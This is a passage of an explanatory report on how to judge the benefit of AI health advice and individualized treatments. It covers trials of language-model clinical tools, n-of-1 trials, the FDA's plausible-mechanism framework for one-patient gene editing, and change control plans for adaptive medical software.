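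The advice may have had less effect because the officers often did not follow it fully. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool issued its most serious type of alert, and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in only 20% and partly in another 57%. Agweyu and colleagues also note that newer models may do better than GPT-4o.

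A trial of advice given directly to the public did not show clear benefits either. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Some discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and 75% of them later reported following its advice. After two weeks, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, their well-being had not improved compared with that of people who had chatted casually with the model. Two weeks is a short time for career advice to help, so the trial is better evidence that people act on such advice than that the advice is useless.

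*Bloom* (2025) compares an exercise app with and without a language model as coach in a randomized study. Self-reported weekly activity rose by 334 intensity-weighted minutes with the model and 346 without it. These changes varied so much between people that the model could still have a sizable effect in either direction.

Results for blood pressure are mixed. *Effectiveness of chatbot interventions in individuals for hypertension management*, a review that is not limited to language models, found five studies that reported blood pressure. In one, patients in a program with a chatbot were more likely than those in usual care to have controlled blood pressure after 6 and 12 months. Two other comparisons showed no significant difference between groups.

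### Why good ratings do not show benefit

In the Kenyan trial, experts who reviewed a sample of 2,000 consultations were more likely to approve of the treatment plan if the officer had used the tool (odds ratio 1.71). Judged by expert ratings alone, the trial would have looked like a clear success. Ratings were also promising in an earlier study of a similar tool in the same clinics, for which Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues analyzed 39,849 visits (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, 2025). Muriuki reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with that tool (*AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*, 2025).

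*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Nigeria, suggests why ratings can be misleading. The researchers asked health workers at two clinics to write a care plan for each patient and revise it after feedback from a language model. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia.

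The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the health workers did not detect significantly more cases of the three conditions with the revised plans. They followed about a third of the model's suggestions and were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

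A reviewer who sees only the notes can judge whether a plan fits the notes, but not whether the health worker missed a symptom. A language model can make the notes more complete and consistent without making the diagnosis more accurate. Even the doctors' ratings did not measure the effect of the health workers' plans on patients' health, because for ethical reasons no patient received treatment based on those plans.

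Plausible advice is reasonable to try because it fits what experts already believe. But a chatbot could plausibly tell a woman with migraines to give up coffee, or to drink the same amount of it every day. An expert might approve of either, so approval doesn't show which is better for her. The experts in the sepsis experiments faced the same problem.

Satisfied users might have done just as well without the advice. If 90% of people with a cold recover within two weeks whatever they do, a chatbot that recommends a useless vitamin to all of them will have nine apparent successes for every failure.

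Users may also come to like an adviser by getting used to it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Some used a model that had information about them from a survey or earlier conversations, and others used one that had none. Repeated use had more effect than personalization on how competent and useful people found the model.

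Greater engagement or confidence also doesn't necessarily mean better health. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* describes a trial in which 64% of people completed an AI-led diabetes prevention program and 50% completed one led by human coaches, but about 12.5% of each group met a combined target for weight loss and exercise. *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* describes another trial, in which an AI coaching app made people more confident about controlling their blood pressure. Their systolic pressure was only 2 mm Hg lower than the comparison group's, a difference that could be due to chance.

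### Letting the model suggest and the patient test

*Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining large general-purpose models with n-of-1 trials. The model would suggest treatments and estimate how likely each is to be best for the patient. When the uncertainty or the stakes are high, the patient would test the leading candidates on herself in an n-of-1 trial. The model would then combine her results with its original estimates.

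In one example, a woman has 12 migraine days a month. The model gives regular sleep a 32% chance of being her best option, a magnesium supplement 30%, cutting down on caffeine 23%, and the drug propranolol 15%. Any option above 25% goes into a trial, so she compares regular sleep, magnesium and a placebo over six two-week periods.

The proposal addresses two weaknesses of relying on a model alone. The model's prediction doesn't have to be right for this patient, because she can find out if it is wrong. The trial also compares treatments, so it measures how much each one helps her instead of predicting how well she will do.

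The 25% rule, however, does not select the cases where a trial is most useful. If the model gave magnesium a 95% chance of being best, the rule would still recommend a trial that the woman hardly needs. If the model could not distinguish between ten options and gave each a 10% chance, none would qualify. A better rule would be to run a trial when the result could change her choice and the likely gain is worth 12 weeks of testing.

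The trial is also too short to give a clear answer. The woman has 12 migraine days a month, so her chance of a migraine on any given day is 40%. If the days are independent, four weeks on magnesium and four on placebo give a margin of error of nearly 8 days a month for the difference. Magnesium would have to prevent six or seven of her 12 migraine days for her to be 90% sure from her own data that it prevents at least two. Migraines often last more than one day, which makes the data even noisier.

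Starting from the model's prediction would narrow the range, but the answer would then depend partly on a prediction that may not apply to her. Her trial also couldn't show that a treatment the model ranked low, such as propranolol, would have worked best.

The choice of outcome also matters. For trials that compare versions of the model's advice, Konigorski and colleagues list user satisfaction, task success and engagement as possible outcomes. Even a well-run trial that measured satisfaction would find the advice the user likes most, which may not be the advice that most improves her health.

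### Advice that is urgent, irreversible or slow to work

An n-of-1 trial needs a treatment that the patient can start, stop and repeat. If a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance, he can't try staying at home first. Researchers could still test the chatbot's policy on many people, for example by comparing how often people with and without the chatbot reach the hospital in time.

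Surgery can't be undone, and chemotherapy may do lasting harm. Konigorski and colleagues therefore exclude both from self-experiments and would require evidence from ordinary randomized trials instead. They would allow trials of common medications under medical supervision, and of supplements and lifestyle changes with the patient's informed consent. They also suggest using n-of-1 trials when the stakes are high, but a patient often can't test the decisions with the highest stakes.

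Some treatments are reversible but take too long to show their effect. A man may take a statin for 20 years and never learn whether it prevented a heart attack. He can test whether the tablets cause muscle pain, as the SAMSON participants did, or measure his cholesterol after a few weeks. Neither test shows whether the drug will prevent a heart attack, so he has to rely on trials that counted heart attacks in thousands of people.

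When no population trial can check a treatment decision tailored to one person, developers can keep the language model from making that decision. UpDoc, an app for people with type 2 diabetes, takes this approach to insulin doses. According to the FDA, the US drug and device regulator, a health professional sets the instructions for adjusting each patient's dose, and the app helps the patient follow them. The law firm Steptoe says a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, while a language model handles the conversation.

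Because the dosing rules are fixed, researchers can test them on a group in the usual way. The trial would still need to include the conversation, since a patient who misreports a reading or misunderstands an instruction could take the wrong dose even if the algorithm works correctly.

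## Gene editing for one patient: how a regulator judges what it cannot trial

Researchers can test UpDoc's dosing rules on a group, but some new gene therapies have only one possible patient, because they correct a mutation that doctors have found in nobody else. An n-of-1 trial wouldn't work either, because the change to the patient's DNA is permanent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to work out what evidence could justify approval, and it relies on knowing how the treatment works and what happens to patients who don't get it.

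### KJ Muldoon's treatment

KJ Muldoon, an infant in Philadelphia, was born with a severe deficiency of the liver enzyme CPS1. The body produces ammonia when it breaks down protein, and the liver needs CPS1 to turn the ammonia into urea. Without it, ammonia builds up and can damage the brain or kill. About half of babies with the severe form die in early infancy. Doctors can restrict protein and give drugs that remove nitrogen until the child is big enough for a liver transplant.

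A team at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) and Penn Medicine made a base editor, which changes a single letter of DNA, to correct one of KJ's two faulty copies of the gene. Tiny fatty particles carried it to his liver. CHOP reports that he had spent his first months in the hospital on a very restrictive diet before receiving the first dose in February 2025. He had received two more by April.

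Musunuru and colleagues described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that May. In the seven weeks after the first dose, KJ could eat more protein, and his doctors halved his dose of nitrogen-removing medicine. He also got through viral infections, which can cause a dangerous rise in ammonia. The team saw no serious side effects.

This is good evidence that the editor helped. More protein and less medicine should both have raised his ammonia, and a missing enzyme does not normally start working on its own. But the doctors who set his diet and medication knew he had been treated, and he might have tolerated some of the changes without the treatment. A baby's tolerance for protein also depends on how fast he is growing. The team judged a liver biopsy too risky, so nobody knows how many of his liver cells the editor corrected. Seven weeks was also too short to show whether the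 benefit would last or whether the editor had caused harm that would appear years later.

KJ's survival adds less evidence than the 50% death rate suggests. That rate counts deaths from birth onward, and many of these babies die within weeks. KJ was already over six months old at his first dose, so he should be compared with untreated babies who had survived as long under similar care.

### What the FDA wants to know

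FDA officials outlined a "plausible mechanism" approach in the same journal in November 2025, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The agency set out the details in a draft guidance, FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). The framework has five elements:

1. A specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality clearly causes the disease.
2. The treatment acts on that abnormality or on something closely connected to it.
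3. Researchers know the disease's natural history, meaning its usual course in untreated patients.
4. Tests confirm that the treatment reached its target and, for a gene editor, made the intended change.
5. The patient's health or the course of the disease improves.

KJ's case is weakest on the fourth element because no one examined his liver cells. That would not necessarily rule out approval, since the FDA would accept laboratory or clinical data as confirmation.

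The legal standard is still "substantial evidence of effectiveness". The FDA expects developers to meet it with one well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory results. The study may be very small, and it will usually include the first people to receive the treatment. Developers therefore have to plan it as a test of effectiveness from the start, and explain why they can't run a randomized trial.

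The FDA also recommends observing patients while the developer is still making the drug, which shows how fast the disease is progressing and how much the symptoms vary. Developers should also choose their outcomes and analysis in advance. Suppose a child has ten symptoms that vary independently, and each has a 20% chance of improving without treatment. The chance that at least one improves is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so a researcher who picks the outcome afterwards could usually report a success even if the treatment did nothing.

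### When one patient's improvement is convincing

In some cases, the FDA would accept a comparison of a patient's health before and after treatment. The effect would have to be "dramatic or self-evident", follow soon after treatment, and be unlikely to have occurred on its own. For a disease that gets worse slowly, the agency wants detailed records of untreated patients as a comparison group. If symptoms come and go, it suggests following patients for longer or using a different measure of benefit.

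Bayes' rule shows why these differences matter:

odds that the treatment works, given improvement = odds beforehand × (chance of improvement if it works / chance of improvement if it doesn't)

Knowledge of the mechanism affects the odds beforehand. The disease's natural history supplies the chance of improvement if the treatment doesn't work. Suppose that 80% of patients improve if the treatment works, and that one patient has improved. The probability that the treatment works is then:

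| Probability before treating anyone | 1% of untreated patients improve | 30% of untreated patients improve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (well-supported mechanism) | 99% | 73% |
| 10% (little known about the mechanism) | 90% | 23% |

In a disease where patients almost never improve, one recovery after treatment is strong evidence that the treatment worked, even if its mechanism is doubtful. When symptoms fluctuate, the patient might have improved anyway, so a lot of doubt remains even if the mechanism is well supported.

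Treating more patients helps only if the estimate of how untreated patients fare is accurate. If three out of three patients with the fluctuating disease improve, the probability that the well-supported treatment works rises from 73% to 95%. But if 60% of untreated patients now improve, because general care is better than when researchers collected the records, the correct probability is only about 70%. Records can also make a disease look worse than it is, because doctors are less likely to diagnose mild cases.

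A treatment can also hit its target and still do harm. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because people with these irregularities were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers tested two of the drugs in the randomized Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on placebo.

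The choice of measure therefore affects which kind of approval a developer can seek. If evidence has established that a laboratory measure predicts clinical benefit, the FDA can grant ordinary approval based on that measure. If the measure is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, the developer can seek accelerated approval but must verify the benefit in a further study. The FDA can withdraw the approval if that study fails.

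Most of the AI advice in the earlier sections falls on the weak side of the table. Insulin lowers blood sugar by a well-understood mechanism, and a sensor shows the effect within hours, but neither fact settles whether the woman with diabetes should take 24 units instead of 20. The effect of the extra four units may be small compared with the normal variation in her readings, and the larger dose could push her blood sugar too low.

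Known mechanisms give even less support to the AI Clinician's choices. Doctors know how vasopressors raise blood pressure, but not why a patient in one of the program's 750 states should be more likely to survive on the dose it chooses than on the next dose up. The FDA's draft framework would not cover either program in any case, because it defines therapies as drugs and biological products.

### One application for a family of editors

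KJ's editor is of little use to a child with a different mutation in the same gene. But a developer may only have to change the guide RNA, the part that directs the editor to the right place in the DNA. In October 2026, FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* proposed a way to approve these versions of an editor together.

*One BLA, Multiple Variants*, a summary by the Michigan industry association MichBio, explains that the proposal covers diseases caused by known mutations in a single gene. All the variants must aim for the same editing outcome, such as restoring the gene's normal function. In the original application, the developer defines an "individualized feature space", which sets limits on the parts that may vary. The FDA would treat a new variant within those limits as a manufacturing change, not a separate product.

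A new variant would not always need its own clinical trial, but it would still need laboratory tests. In its February draft, the FDA asks for evidence that the variant edits its target in cells, and for a search for unintended edits elsewhere in the DNA. Widening the limits would require the agency's prior approval, according to MichBio, and a change that fundamentally alters the product or adds significant new risks could require a new application.

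The approach depends on how well laboratory results predict outcomes in patients. Suppose a trial tests three variants that correct between 40% and 60% of cells in the laboratory, and nearly all the patients improve. A fourth variant that corrects 50% of cells will probably help too. If it corrects only 15%, the trial gives much less reason to expect a benefit, even though the mechanism is the same. Nexithon Technologies' *The FDA's Feature Space Turns Gene Editing Into a Platform Business* (2026) reports that the FDA expects the variants tested in patients to represent the full range a developer wants to cover. MichBio cautions that the draft does not by itself establish that laboratory findings predict patients' outcomes.

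### Drafts, and a dispute over common diseases

The FDA issued both documents as drafts with nonbinding recommendations, and neither appears to have become final by early December 2026. The comment period for the October draft closed on November 27. FDA's *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in the Development of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2026), a related draft from June, is also marked "not for implementation". Developers can seek approval for individualized treatments under existing law, but the details of the FDA's recommendations may change.

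One dispute is about how widely the framework should apply. Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe of the University of Pennsylvania support it for treatments that only one or a few people can use. In their comment to the FDA, *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (Penn LDI, 2026), they warn that applying it more widely could inappropriately lower the agency's standards.

They see a conflict between the February draft and what FDA leaders have said. In the draft, the FDA asks developers to show that the mutation is unique to the patient or patients and that a randomized trial is not feasible. But in their journal article, the officials described the approach as "also available for common diseases" with unmet need, and a senior official later said the agency would not limit it to ultra-rare ones. Lynch and Joffe had also objected to the FDA announcing the policy in a journal before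 publishing a draft for public comment.

Their concern about common diseases is justified. Rarity explains why a developer can't run a large trial, but it doesn't make the remaining evidence stronger. If a treatment for a common disease has a large effect, a randomized trial can be small. If 80% of treated patients improve and only 1% of untreated patients do, eight people per group would usually be enough. If the effect is too small for such a trial to detect, a before-and-after comparison won't establish it either.

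### Approving software changes in advance

Developers of AI software have a similar problem when they want to keep improving a product the FDA has already authorized. A change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews specified future changes in advance, and the developer can then make them without a new submission.

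In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans, and the agency issued final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024. This approach is therefore further along than the gene-editing proposals. Under the guidance, a plan should describe the changes, explain how the developer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The testing protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the performance tests and how updates reach users.

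The October draft recommends something similar for gene editing, an agreed protocol for changes after approval. The two approaches compare as follows:

| | Individualized gene editors (draft) | AI software (final guidance) |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The gene and the intended editing outcome | The intended use of the software |
| What may change | Specified parts, such as the guide RNA, within preset limits | Specified features, for example through retraining on new data |
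| What each change must pass | Laboratory tests of intended and unintended edits | Performance tests with criteria set in advance |
| Changes outside the limits | Further FDA review | Usually a new submission |

Suppose a program looks for tumors in X-rays, and its developer plans to retrain it every six months. The plan could require each new version to find at least as many tumors as the current one, without more false alarms, in a set of X-rays that the developer never uses for training. If a version fails, the developer can't release it under the plan.

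### Could a plan cover software that adapts to each patient?

In its AI guidance, the FDA allows for updates that are the same on every device and updates that differ between hospitals or individual patients, and asks developers to specify which kind they intend. It also allows for updates that the software makes automatically. But it recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the developer can verify and validate, which is hard to do when each patient gets a different change.

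A developer can check the X-ray program against later scans or biopsies, but has no such check for treatment advice. An n-of-1 trial would be too slow for software that keeps changing.

The number of changes also makes errors hard to avoid. If a program updates itself weekly for each of 10,000 patients, it makes 520,000 changes a year. Suppose 1% are harmful and an automatic check catches 80% of those. More than 1,000 harmful changes a year would still reach patients. A stricter check would stop more of them but would probably block more useful changes too.

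A more realistic plan would cover the updating procedure, which researchers can test on a group. The plan could also limit how far the software moves from its original settings and prevent updates when there is too little data. If a patient's readings got worse, the software could return to an earlier version.

These limits can prevent some dangerous changes, but they provide less evidence than the laboratory tests in gene editing. Those tests check whether a new guide RNA makes the edit meant to help the patient, while a limit on insulin doses only rules out extreme doses.

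A good simulator could come closer to a laboratory test. In 2008, the FDA accepted a computer simulator of type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests of automated insulin delivery. A developer could run each patient's updated settings through such a simulator before the settings take effect. This is plausible for insulin because researchers understand fairly well how it affects blood sugar. They know much less about how a phone message affects walking, so a simulator would be a weaker test of an app like HeartSteps.

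Some personal adaptation may not need a plan. If a program learns only from its own user, its learning code can be a single fixed policy, as in the exercise agent for endometriosis. The developer could test that policy in a randomized trial and submit it to the FDA as part of the original product. The agency might treat the resulting adjustments as normal operation or as changes to the device, depending on the details.

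A program that also learns from other users is harder to evaluate this way, because its users may change after the trial. A plan works better if the developer releases what the program has learned in occasional updates for everyone. The developer can then test each update on patients whose data it has not used. For treatment advice, it would still face the problems of off-policy evaluation or need a new trial.

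### Watching for harm after approval

The FDA expects to know little about an individualized therapy's safety when it approves the therapy, so it will probably require developers to collect more data afterwards. It may also ask them to check whether the treatment keeps working. For gene editing, follow-up may have to continue for years, because some harms could take that long to appear.

A small study without side effects is weak evidence of safety. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is

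1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 95% for one patient, 26% for ten, and 1% for about 300.

Combining data from several gene editors can help measure the risks they share. If a hundred patients with a hundred different mutations receive editors delivered in the same fatty particles, their results can show how often the particles cause liver damage. But because only one patient receives each guide RNA, the combined data can't show how often it makes an unintended edit. For that risk, the developer has to rely on laboratory tests and long-term monitoring of that patient.

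Monitoring adaptive software has a similar weakness, because patients can improve on average even when the adaptation harms some of them. The developer could look for patients who get much worse after an update, but many of them would have got worse without it.

Software has an advantage over gene editing because a randomized comparison can continue after approval. The last step in Zhao's evidence ladder is checking whether a benefit lasts after launch, and such a comparison would test this directly. The developer could randomly assign 1,000 of 10,000 willing users to keep a safe version that does not adapt, then compare them with the other 9,000. If time in range had a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for the average difference would be about 1 point. The FDA could ask for such a comparison as part of a change control plan, along with a rule for turning off the adaptation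 if its benefit disappears.
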